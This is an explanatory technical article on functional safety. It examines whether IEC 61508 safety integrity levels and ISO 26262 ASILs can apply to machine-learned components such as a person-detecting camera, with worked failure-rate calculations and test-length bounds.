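# Can safety integrity levels be assigned to machine-learned components?

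## What a safety integrity level is and how its numbers are set

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade, from 1 to 4, of how dependably protective equipment must work. The scale comes from IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Engineers apply the standard to emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, railway signals, crane load indicators and machine guards, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. Higher levels require dangerous failures to be rarer and the equipment's builders to follow stricter rules.

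The IEC's committees wrote the SIL scheme for relays, circuits and programs that people write line by line. Manufacturers now also want to protect people with machine learning, in which a computer sets a program's parameters by fitting them to data. Those parameters determine what the program does. A part made this way is called a learned component, such as a camera whose neural network recognises people. Whether the scheme can cover such a camera depends on what the levels measure and where their numbers come from.

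### From a hazard to a safety function

A factory might use a camera to protect people from a machine's rotating blade. When a person comes within two metres, the camera's software sends a signal, a switch cuts the power to the motor, and a brake stops the blade within a second. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, counts sensors that detect people near a machine among the standard safety devices, with the light curtain as the example. The camera needs much more computing than a light curtain, which uses a simple beam.

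The definitions part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) provides the terms for analysing such a machine. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the blade. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, here a person reaching the blade while it turns. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, so the scheme requires a social judgement before any engineering begins.

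A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one specified hazardous event. In the example, the function is "when a person comes within two metres, stop the blade within one second". A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect someone when needed, as when a person walks up and the blade keeps turning. If the camera reacts to a shadow and stops the machine unnecessarily, engineers class the failure as safe because nobody is hurt, although the factory loses some production.

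IEC's basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) works through the example of a similar machine, which has a blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis establishes that the blade must stop within one second if anyone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more. The risk assessment then determines how certain that stop must be, based on whether a failure would bruise the operator or sever a hand, and whether operators lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. In the guide's example, the resulting requirement is SIL 2.

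### The four bands

Each level corresponds to a range of failure figures, which the standard expresses in two ways. For a function that is rarely called on, the standard uses the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFDavg), which is the chance that the function is out of order when someone needs it. For a function in frequent or constant use, it uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). The dividing line is one demand a year, as Carrone (2016) explains in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, written for engineers who run particle accelerators. The bands below come from Lundteigen's lecture slides, *IEC 61508 livsyklus og SIL analyse*.

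| Level | PFDavg (at most one demand a year) | PFH (more frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns describe roughly the same frequency of harm. Carrone calls the hourly figures more demanding by a factor of ten thousand, but most of that gap comes from the difference in units. A year has 8,760 hours, close to ten thousand, so a function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in a thousand allows about one hazardous event in ten million hours.

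The table stops at SIL 4 because IEC set a 10⁻⁵ probability of dangerous failure on demand and 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour as the lowest targets that anyone may set for a single safety-related system. Its committee took those figures as the limit of what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. One dangerous failure in a billion hours is one in about 114,000 years. *Concepts and Requirements*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives railway signalling as the usual case of a claim at this level.

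### Working out a level for the camera

Suppose that a fence surrounds the machine and that people almost never enter while the blade is turning. The plant expects one such entry a year, and without the camera each entry would be a hazardous event. The company decides that it can tolerate one such event in 500 years. The camera system may therefore fail on no more than one entry in 500:

PFDavg = (1/500 per year) ÷ (1 per year) = 0.002

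That figure lies between 0.001 and 0.01, so the function needs SIL 2. If the company had settled on one event in 5,000 years, the target would be 0.0002 and the same camera would need SIL 3, because the level depends on how much risk reduction someone has decided to require. IEC 61508 does not list levels for particular machines or prescribe a method for choosing them.

Next the engineers check whether their hardware is good enough. Suppose that the camera, its computer, the power switch and the brake together suffer 2 dangerous failures in ten million hours, a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and that these failures stay hidden until a technician tests the whole system once a year. Just after a test the probability that the system is dead is practically zero. It then grows almost in a straight line, reaching about λt after t hours and λT just before the next test, where T is the interval of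 8,760 hours. The average height of a line that climbs from zero to λT is half of λT:

PFDavg ≈ λT ÷ 2 = (2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0009

The hardware meets the target of 0.002. It would still do so if tested every two years (about 0.0018) but not every three (about 0.0026), so the claim depends on the maintenance schedule. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, a test that finds every fault, and prompt repair.

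If the fence were removed and workers walked past all day, someone would approach a failed camera within minutes, too soon for the yearly test to help. The measure becomes PFH, which here is the failure rate itself, 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 570 years. In this use the hardware falls in the SIL 2 band, whereas the same hardware behind the fence, with a 0.0009 probability of failure on demand, falls in the SIL 3 band.

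To achieve a level, a designer must not only show that the calculated failure value falls within that level's band, but also satisfy rules on how many hardware faults the system can survive and deal with a class of failures that the calculation leaves out.

### Failures with a rate and failures without one

A random hardware failure results from physical degradation, such as a capacitor drying out or a contact welding shut, and occurs at an unpredictable time. However, a large population of units fails at a fairly steady rate, which an engineer can use in the arithmetic above. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's glossary, uses a broader definition that includes human slips from tiredness or stress, since these may also occur at a predictable rate.

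A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation. Every copy of the product carries the same fault, and the failure recurs under the same conditions. The IEC's definition of the term also appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions.

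Carrone's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The guidance software, which came from the older Ariane 4, tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, but the number was too large and the guidance unit shut itself down. The backup unit, with identical hardware and software, had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read a diagnostic pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence. No part had worn out, so duplication, which works well against faults such as dried-out capacitors, did not help, and a third identical unit would have failed as well.

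When safety functions consisted only of hardware, engineers could more or less equate safety with reliability. They added up the failure rates of the components, often using a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into a large one. Carrone points out that the accuracy of these sums was always open to question, since some rates came from past use and others were estimates. The method does not work at all for software, because software does not wear out, all its faults are systematic, and it has no component failure rates to add.

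IEC's committee therefore treated the two kinds of failure differently. For random hardware failures, the designer calculates PFDavg or PFH and compares the result with the band. For systematic failures, whose probability IEC says "cannot in general be quantified", the designer follows prescribed techniques, and the SIL determines how strictly. An IEC note reproduced by the automation company Omron identifies where this grading is explicit, including two annexes of tables in the part on software.

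SIL 1 requires sound engineering: a quality system, a repeatable and documented process, thorough verification, and independent assessment. Carrone also lists coding practices that the software part recommends, such as modular design, limits on module size, and checks for values outside their expected range. Higher levels require more rigour. For instance, testing every branch of the program is "recommended" at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

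A developer who has met all the requirements may treat the target figure as achieved. So software in a SIL 3 function has no calculated failure rate. Engineers add up the failure rates of the sensor, the computer's electronics and the actuator, but include none for the program. This is why Lundteigen and Rausand present the bands as relating SIL to measures of random hardware failure.

Carrone argues that the choice of techniques for each level rests on value judgements, that following them carefully does not necessarily produce the stated integrity, and that nobody could prove it if it did. The IEC's own account is similar, since it bases the requirements on experience and judgement from industrial practice. For conventional software, then, "SIL 3" means that competent people followed a process which the profession trusts for that level of risk. This weakens one common objection to learned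 components, that nobody can calculate their failure rate from their design, because nobody can do so for ordinary code either. Ordinary code does, however, have an agreed set of techniques that have been used for decades.

### What belongs to the function and what to its parts

A SIL applies to a complete safety function. According to the IEC's guide to the standard, this includes everything from the sensor through the control logic to the final actuator, as well as any critical action by a human operator. A safety function with an excellent camera can still fail because its brake is worn. If a system performs several safety functions without enough independence between them, the whole system must meet the requirements of the highest SIL among them.

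Manufacturers nevertheless sell cameras, controllers and valves separately, and buyers need to know what each one can be used for. In the standard's terms, each element contributes a hardware failure rate and a systematic capability to the function. The hardware failure rates are added together. The example's total of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour could be the sum of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the camera and its computer, 0.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the power switch and 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the brake. Systematic capability is a grade from SC 1 to SC 4 that expresses confidence that the element's systematic faults are controlled well enough for a function at the corresponding SIL. A chain of elements has the lowest systematic capability found among them. Two sufficiently independent elements that can each perform the function may together count as one grade higher than either alone, but a designer may claim this increase only once.

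So when a brochure advertises a "SIL 2 camera", this means, at best, that the camera has the systematic capability and hardware data to serve in a safety function of up to SIL 2, if the rest of the chain is also good enough. According to a note in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft new edition that the British standards body BSI opened for comment, a developer can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but this does not produce a final SIL statement for that part.

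For the same reason, it is more useful to ask whether a learned component can support a SIL claim for the function it serves than whether a neural network can have a SIL. The answer depends on what could take the place of a systematic capability for parameters that no programmer wrote.

### The road vehicle counterpart

Car makers use a separate scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ISO 26262. It runs from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D. An assessor takes a hazardous event, such as a car braking hard for no reason on a motorway, and rates it on three inputs:

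- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 to E4, for how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter;
- controllability, from C0 to C3, for how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a level. If none of the ratings is zero, adding their digits gives the same result. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while a lower sum requires only ordinary quality management. An event rated S3, E4 and C2 has a sum of 9 and therefore needs ASIL C. Unlike the allocation for the factory camera, this procedure contains no explicit figure for tolerable risk. The committee built its judgement about tolerable risk into the table.

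For hardware, ISO 26262 sets three numerical targets. One is for the hourly rate of random hardware failures that violate the safety goal, and the other two are for how well the design copes with faults. The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that does not come from faults that lead directly to danger. Excluding those faults, the latent fault metric is the share of the remaining failure rate that comes from faults that would not stay hidden until a second fault occurred.

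| Level | Random hardware failures per hour | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ | at least 99% | at least 90% |
| ASIL C | below 10⁻⁷ | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| ASIL B (recommended values) | below 10⁻⁷ | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| ASIL A | no target | no target | no target |

There is no official conversion between SILs and ASILs. The ASIL D figure equals the upper limit of the SIL 4 band, but engineers usually treat ASIL D as comparable to SIL 3. ISO 26262 treats software the same way its parent standard does, using the level to determine how rigorous development must be without assigning the program a failure rate.

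### How a network is trained, frozen and tested

To build the factory camera's network, developers collect many pictures, label each one according to whether it shows a person, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. A training algorithm runs the network on the training pictures, compares its outputs with the labels, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters, often millions of them, to reduce the error. The developers use the validation pictures to compare versions and decide when to stop. Then they freeze the parameters and measure performance on the test pictures, which were not used in the fitting. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes this sequence and the steps that follow in service, where the operator monitors the inputs and outputs, and the developers retrain and retest the network if performance slips. The network does not learn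 while the camera is in use, so its parameters stay as tested until someone installs a new version.

Myklebust and colleagues describe the trained network as an indirect implementation of the specification, which fits awkwardly with IEC 61508. A programmer who writes a range check can point to the requirement behind it. The requirement behind the network is "detect people", but in practice the labelled pictures define what counts as a person. The Bureau of Indian Standards text draws a similar contrast between conventional software, where engineers know a great deal about avoiding systematic failures, and learned functions, whose behaviour depends more on observed data than on a specification.

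Suppose the finished network misses the person in 20 of 10,000 test pictures that show one. Its measured miss rate is 0.002, which equals the PFDavg target for the fenced machine but does not show that the target is met. The test counts single pictures, while a demand on the safety function is a person's whole approach, during which the camera takes many pictures and the network may miss the same dark jacket in every one. The developers also chose the test pictures, which may differ from those the camera takes in the factory. Finally, the target covers the complete function, and the hardware already accounts for 0.0009 of it.

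Under the rules for conventional software, the network's misses would not be included in that sum, because a program has no failure rate. BSI's draft confirms that the SIL concept can apply to the electronics that run the network, whatever algorithm they execute. It is not settled whether the concept can also apply to the network's frozen parameters, and specialists disagree even about whether a missed person counts as a systematic or a random failure.

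## Whether a learned component fails at random or systematically

When a neural network fails to detect a person, the miss can be classed as a random failure or a systematic one. Engineers must add random misses to the hardware's failure rate, whereas for systematic ones they rely on a strict development process. Specialists have argued for both classifications, and a German standards group has added a separate category for failures that stem from uncertainty.

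### Why the failures look systematic

A frozen network performs the same calculation every time. If it misses a kneeling worker in a picture, it will miss the worker every time it is given that picture, and so will every copy of the network. The error goes away only when someone retrains the network or changes the design around it, which is close to how the IEC defines a systematic failure.

The usual causes of a network's errors fit that definition too. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists three. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the right answer for every picture (approximation error). The training pictures are only a sample of all possible ones (estimation error). The training algorithm may not find the best parameters the data allow (optimisation error). Developers can reduce these errors with a larger network, more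 pictures or better training. Some errors would remain even in the best possible network, for instance when a pallet hides the person from the camera. A second camera on the opposite wall could show the person, so such errors are shortcomings in the design of the safety function.

Delseny and colleagues, who come mostly from the aircraft, railway and car industries, nevertheless conclude that learned models show both random and systematic errors. They argue that current software design standards therefore do not apply, because those standards deal only with systematic errors. They reason partly that fitting a model to data involves chance, since a slightly different set of training pictures would have produced a different network. Chance does partly determine which network the developers get, but once they freeze the parameters, it has no further influence on what that network does with a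 given picture.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes the strictest case against treating the failures as random. Khlaaf objects to AI researchers borrowing hardware techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. The technique assumes that engineers know what each part does and how often it breaks. Software fails differently, for example when two threads of a program wrongly use the same variable at once. Khlaaf concludes that measuring software's safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind its failures. In Khlaaf's view, learned models have the same limitations and more, because of their size and complexity.

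Whether the measurement is feasible depends on how low a rate someone wants to claim, since lower rates need longer tests. The point about design problems holds however low the rate is. The camera's network missed 20 people in 10,000 test pictures, and its miss rate is the same whether those 20 have nothing in common or are all kneeling. If they are all kneeling, and the test set contained only 25 kneeling people, a mechanic who kneels beside the machine has little protection. Looking at the 20 pictures would reveal this, but the rate alone would not. This is a reason not to rely on a rate by itself, but it is no objection to measuring one and then examining the errors.

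Khlaaf also calls the behaviour of learned models non-deterministic. That is true of models that pick their outputs partly by chance, but not of a frozen network that sorts pictures into "person" and "no person".

Two German occupational safety bodies argue that the general rule that random faults occur only in hardware, and that software faults are always systematic, is no longer tenable for most machine learning (Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues, 2021, *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*). Their example is an algorithm that keeps learning in use and picks up a strategy its developers did not intend. They say only that frozen models may also be hard to assess. But a wrongly learnt strategy recurs until someone corrects it, so the example shows that systematic faults can be hard to find, not that they are random.

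They also describe a learned component that fits the ordinary software rules. It is a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests fitted to data) that monitors an aluminium die-casting plant for faults in the sensors, network and hardware, and stops the plant when it detects one. Because engineers can read the tree and it does not learn during operation, Mattiuzzo and colleagues accept that recognised software methods are enough to develop and verify it. Those methods can therefore cover a component learned from data, but problems arise when nobody can read the model.

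### Giving the model a share of the failure budget

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland treat the model's errors as random failures. Their argument begins with the hazard analysis, in which an analyst asks what happens if the control system gives a wrong command. The analysis treats the control system as a black box, so it makes no difference whether it contains relays, ordinary code or a neural network. The same methods therefore yield a SIL in every case, and only the rules for checking that the system achieves it may differ. A robot that carries patients would surely need a SIL, while an assistance system that a human can always override normally would not.

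To work out how a learned model could meet this requirement, Braband and Schäbe compare machine learning with fitting a straight line to points on a graph. They use four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four have the same relevant summary statistics to at least two decimal places, although one follows a curve, one contains an outlier, and in one a single remote point determines the slope. Good summary statistics therefore do not prove that a model has the right form or that its data are representative.

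A theorem shows that a network with one hidden layer and enough nodes can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. But the theorem does not guarantee anything about the training data, and someone still has to justify the assumption that a continuous function separates the classes. Braband and Schäbe conclude that developers must either classify all the training data correctly or be able to calculate the error probability well.

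They read IEC 61508 as requiring a predictable system. A learned model can be statistically predictable, meaning that its errors occur with a known probability. Those errors would then count as random dangerous failures of the software itself, and the model would use up part of the failure budget that normally goes to the hardware, whereas ordinary software uses none of it.

### The left/right classifier with numbers

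Braband and Schäbe illustrate the calculation with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement, X. The measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L, and those of right objects follow one with mean m_R and standard deviation σ_R. The classifier answers "left" if X is at most a threshold z, and "right" otherwise. It can make two errors:

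α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L) / σ_L), the probability of calling a left object "right"

β = Φ((z − m_R) / σ_R), the probability of calling a right object "left"

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most x.

Suppose "left" means that a person is in danger, so α is the probability of a dangerous error and β is the probability of an error that only causes an unnecessary stop. Let m_L = 0, m_R = 5, both standard deviations be 1, and the threshold be 2. Then α = 1 − Φ(2) ≈ 0.023 and β = Φ(−3) ≈ 0.0013.

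A SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of that 0.1 to the hardware and half to the algorithm. They divide the algorithm's 0.05 again, because developers do not know the true means and standard deviations and must estimate them from a sample:

0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

γ is the probability that a true value lies beyond the bound the developers calculate for it. It appears twice because α depends on two estimates, a mean and a standard deviation. If the true mean and standard deviation are known, the classifier's α of 0.023 is within its allowance of 0.025.

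Now suppose that the developers have only 100 left objects to learn from, and that the sample happens to give exactly the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. Following Braband and Schäbe's text, they must calculate with the least favourable values that the sample leaves plausible, which are upper bounds for both. (The printed formulas for the means have the upper and lower bounds the wrong way round.) At γ = 0.0125 the upper bounds are about 0.23 for the mean and 1.19 for the standard deviation. The dangerous error becomes

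α = 1 − Φ((2 − 0.23) / 1.19) ≈ 0.068

which is nearly three times the allowance. The developers could move the threshold to about 2.56, which brings α back to 0.025 but raises the unnecessary stops from 0.13% to about 0.7% of right objects. Or they could keep the threshold and collect more data, in which case they would need about 18,000 left objects. All this is for SIL 1, with one measurement and distributions of a known shape.

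At SIL 4, the shape of the distribution matters more than the sample size. The limit is 0.0001, and the same division gives α = 0.000025. Even if the mean and standard deviation are known exactly, the threshold must lie about 4.06 standard deviations from the left mean, where a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain no objects. The calculation therefore depends entirely on the normal curve still holding that far out. If the measurements instead followed a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, which has a thicker tail, α would be about 0.0016, or 65 times the allowed value.

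Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the developers know the true model. They then pose a harder problem, in which someone receives points on a plane, already sorted into two classes, and must give a safety argument for a classifier without knowing what process produced the points. They write that if nobody can do this under assumptions that can be checked in practice, at least some kinds of AI algorithm cannot be used in safety-related applications. In the meantime, they see two options, either to use AI only where errors have no critical consequences or to have a simpler conventional system check its decisions and block the dangerous ones.

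Two years later, Braband and Schäbe conceded part of the opposing case in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (2022). They note that if a trained model fails on certain data during validation, it will fail again on the same data in use, and probably on similar data. They write that one could interpret this as a systematic error, and they ask whether a railway may put a system into service when it is known to react wrongly to certain inputs. The railway could exclude those inputs and others close to them. It could instead require error-free validation, but then any error in later trials would cause problems. They conclude that people may have to tolerate some errors, and they still assign part of the permitted failure rate to the model.

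They justify this by saying that the AI is not deterministic and makes decisions with certain probabilities. But their article covers only models that stay unchanged after training, which give the same answer to the same input. The probabilities come from the inputs, as reflected in their requirement that the operating environment must not change.

### Rates borrowed from hardware and from sensors

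Other engineers have tried to give learned components a failure rate of their own. Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, treat AI as a third kind of technology beside hardware and software. They propose a template process, called an AI blueprint, for each AI method. The process takes the component's requirements and a grade of the performance expected of it, and produces the finished component and a figure called λ_AI, after the λ that stands for a hardware failure rate.

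They describe λ_AI as a confidence level that is similar in concept to the hardware failure rate but must be calculated differently, and they leave both the definition and the method to later papers. Braband and Schäbe objected in 2020, and again in 2022, that the quantity has no precise definition. Their criticism is fair, because a hardware failure rate is measured in failures per hour and can be estimated by counting, while a confidence level expresses how sure someone is of a claim. Engineers can't add λ_AI to a hardware failure rate until they know which of the two it is.

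A proposal from Japan is more concrete. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, borrow a criterion from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people. The output of such a sensor also varies with its surroundings, and the specification limits how often that output may be dangerously wrong:

P > 1 − L/D

P is the probability that the output stays within a tolerated error, L is the highest permitted frequency of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of demands per hour. For SIL 3, the required P is given as 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which follows from L = 10⁻⁷ and D = 4. If D were 100, the permitted probability of exceeding the tolerated error would fall to 10⁻⁹ per demand.

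Morikawa and Matsubara apply the criterion to a learned component that measures distance, and assume that its errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose the machine can tolerate an error of 50 cm in either direction. To meet the SIL 3 figure, the component's errors must have a standard deviation of no more than about 9 cm, so that 50 cm is about 5.6 standard deviations. As with the left/right classifier, the claim about very rare errors depends on the tails of a distribution that developers have checked only near its middle. The assumption is also doubtful for a camera, because a network can miss a person entirely, and a normal distribution of distance errors does not account for that failure.

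Morikawa and Matsubara acknowledge that engineers lack experience with the method and that each industry would have to discuss whether the specification suits learned components. They still rate the method, along with relying on a record of past use, as the least burdensome of five approaches.

### Uncertainty as a third category

Putzer also helped lead the work on VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a set of rules for autonomous and AI-based systems from the German electrical engineering association VDE. He explains the reasoning behind it in *Artificial intelligence – for sure!*, an interview published by the research institute fortiss. He says that AI adds a "third type of malfunction, which is related to uncertainty" to the random failures of hardware and the systematic failures of software, and that engineers need new methods to determine how likely a neural network is to fail.

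The rules set out a life cycle, modelled on that of IEC 61508, from the first idea for a product to its monitoring on the market. The Johner Institute's *Why VDE-AR-E 2842-61 trustworthy AI systems doesn't just apply to development* explains them to makers of medical devices. Developers must define the system's uses and state requirements that are traceable through every stage, down to measures of how well the data sets cover the intended situations. They must then gather test reports and analyses into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is trustworthy. The institute recommends the rules but finds them academic in places, and noted that the parts available at the time did not define "risk" or "hazard". VDE has continued the work, and its part on hardware, software and AI blueprints, *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025), is currently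 valid.

None of this yet gives engineers a way to measure the uncertainty. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty*, the partners in a German research project want to describe uncertainties in AI, make them measurable and standardise them internationally in ISO/IEC TS 25223, a specification now in development.

Delseny and colleagues know of no conventional safety assessment that quantifies the accuracy of its own results. Engineers have long handled this uncertainty by making pessimistic assumptions, limiting their claims to foreseeable conditions, analysing the same system in several ways, and revising the analysis after accidents. Quantifying the uncertainty would be useful whether or not it amounts to a separate kind of failure.

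### One network in two factories

A single case can test all three views. Suppose that a frozen network makes a dangerous error on 1 input in 100,000 in its test set. Of every 1,000 test inputs, 999 are ordinary and one is hard, say a person crouching in deep shadow. The network never errs on the ordinary inputs and errs on 1 in 100 of the hard ones:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The company then installs the same network in a second factory, with poorer lighting and more work at floor level. There, ten inputs in every 1,000 are hard:

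0.010 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The dangerous errors are ten times as frequent, although nobody has changed the network's parameters. Their rate depends on both the network and its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. Statisticians include this distribution in the definition of error. Delseny and colleagues, for example, define a model's true error as its average error over inputs and correct answers drawn from a particular distribution, so a different distribution gives a different error.

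How much the rate changes depends on where the network's errors lie. If some of them fall on ordinary inputs, the move does less damage:

| Share of test errors that fall on hard inputs | Error rate in the first factory | Error rate in the second factory |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 18,000 |
| One tenth | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 53,000 |

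The three networks have identical rates in the first factory. To predict what will happen in the second, the engineers need the breakdown, which they can get only by examining individual errors, as Khlaaf's argument suggests.

The function can also lose its SIL because of the change. Suppose that each approach to the machine presents the network with one input and that the hardware never fails. For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. With one error in 100,000 approaches, the first factory meets that limit only if there is less than one approach every ten hours. The second factory, with one error in 10,000, must have less than one every hundred hours.

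The errors are systematic in that the network has the same faults in both factories, and only a new design or more training will remove them. But records of how carefully the developers worked would be identical in both places, so engineers could not tell from them that people in the second factory face ten times the danger. Treating the errors as random gives engineers a figure to work with, but it is wrong by a factor of ten until somebody measures the new profile. Before the move, nobody knows how many hard inputs the second factory will produce. Counting them removes most of that uncertainty, but the network still misses the same people, so the uncertainty describes what the engineers know rather than why the network fails.

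Hardware failure rates also depend on the surroundings. A capacitor, for example, dries out faster in a hot cabinet. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, distinguishes two ways in which new conditions can spoil a rate measured under old ones. They may change the probability, as a heavier load does for a mechanical part, or they may make a probability meaningless, as when high voltage from a railway's power supply reaches a circuit that cannot withstand it and destroys it at once. The second factory changes the network's probability of failure, whereas a lens covered in dust would make that probability meaningless, because the network would then miss everyone. Hardware engineers at least have handbooks of failure rates and know which stresses matter, but often nobody knows which features of a picture make it hard for a network until the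 errors appear.

### What ordinary software has in common with a network

Random inputs produce random-looking failures in ordinary software too. Schäbe explains that a systematic failure is deterministic only in the sense that it has a definite cause. A program that contains an error fails when some outside influence activates the error, and such influences may arrive at random times. The Ariane 5 guidance software also failed only under certain conditions. Its faulty number conversion had done no harm on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number small enough to convert.

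The IADC Lexicon entry that counts human slips as random also allows for failures that depend on demands as well as on time. Under that definition, a probability of error per approach would be acceptable for a network, but equally so for ordinary code. Random inputs therefore cannot justify giving a learned model a share of the failure budget while giving ordinary software none.

Schäbe's account of the standards suggests a better reason. Committees introduced measures against systematic failures so that engineers could neglect those failures in comparison with random ones. Programmers normally correct any fault they find in a safety program, and engineers treat the faults that remain after a strict process as negligible. A network, however, usually enters service with a measured error rate above zero. Morikawa and Matsubara observe that its outputs can be wrong even if its developers fully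 followed a reliable process. If those errors are frequent enough to matter compared with hardware failures, leaving them out of the total failure rate makes the function look safer than it is, whether one calls them random or systematic.

Learned components also lack a complete specification, which helps engineers deal with systematic faults in ordinary code. Engineers use labelled pictures instead. As Putzer and Wozniak point out, engineers therefore cannot trace a requirement to the part of the network that fulfils it. They can identify a wrong answer for a particular picture, but no document defines the right answer for every possible picture, so they cannot derive a complete set of tests.

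The other is a fault that someone can locate. Investigators traced the Ariane failure to one conversion in the code, where a programmer could have added a range check. A network that misses a crouching person has no faulty line, because its output depends on many parameters acting together. Morikawa and Matsubara say the root cause of a wrong output is very hard to find. The usual remedy is to add pictures of crouching people and retrain the network, which may change parameters throughout it and make it miss people it used to detect. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining, so an error rate measured on the old version does not carry over to the new one.

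## How much testing a failure rate claim needs

Developers can claim a failure rate for a frozen version of a network if they test that version for long enough, in conditions that resemble its intended use. The same short calculation gives the required test length for a neural network, an ordinary program or a brake.

### The bound from a test without failures

At the fenced machine, the hardware uses up 0.0009 of the permitted failure probability of 0.002, which leaves 0.0011 for the network. Suppose that testers stage n entries and the network detects the person every time. If it misses a person with probability p per entry, and the entries are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers take as their upper limit the value of p at which such a run of successes would happen only one time in twenty:

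(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 and gives 95% confidence. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6, the logarithm of 100. Testers need about 2,700 entries without a miss to lower the limit to 0.0011 at 95% confidence. At one entry a minute, that takes 45 hours, so the amount of testing is no obstacle to SIL 2 behind the fence.

If the network misses one person during the test, the limit rises to 4.7/n and the testers need about 4,300 entries. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* shows how to get the multiplier (here 4.7) for any number of failures from the chi-squared distribution. For the network that missed 20 people in 10,000 test pictures, the 95% upper limit is 0.0029, even if every picture counts as an independent demand.

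*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. Strictly, it means that a component with a failure rate above the claimed limit would pass the test less than one time in twenty. The probability that the claim is true also depends on what people knew about the component before the test.

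For a function in constant use, testers count hours instead of demands. With a constant dangerous failure rate λ, the probability of t hours without failure is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t.

### Hours for each level

The demands and the first column of hours in the table below come from applying the formula to the upper limit of each level's band, at 95% confidence. The last column comes from Annex D of Part 7 of the standard (IEC, 2000), which gives guidance on judging existing software by its record.

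| Level | Demands without failure | Hours without failure | Hours without failure in Annex D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 3 billion |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 300 million |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 30 million |
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 3 million |

The minimum is 300,000 hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. Anyone following Annex D needs ten times as many, 3 million and 3 billion, because its committee used the lower end of each band. Annex D's figures for demands, not shown here, are also ten times higher. Braband and Schäbe give 3 million hours for SIL 1, which matches Annex D, but 300 million for SIL 4, which matches the upper limit of the band, so their figures differ by a factor of 100 although the failure rates for the two levels differ by a factor of 1,000.

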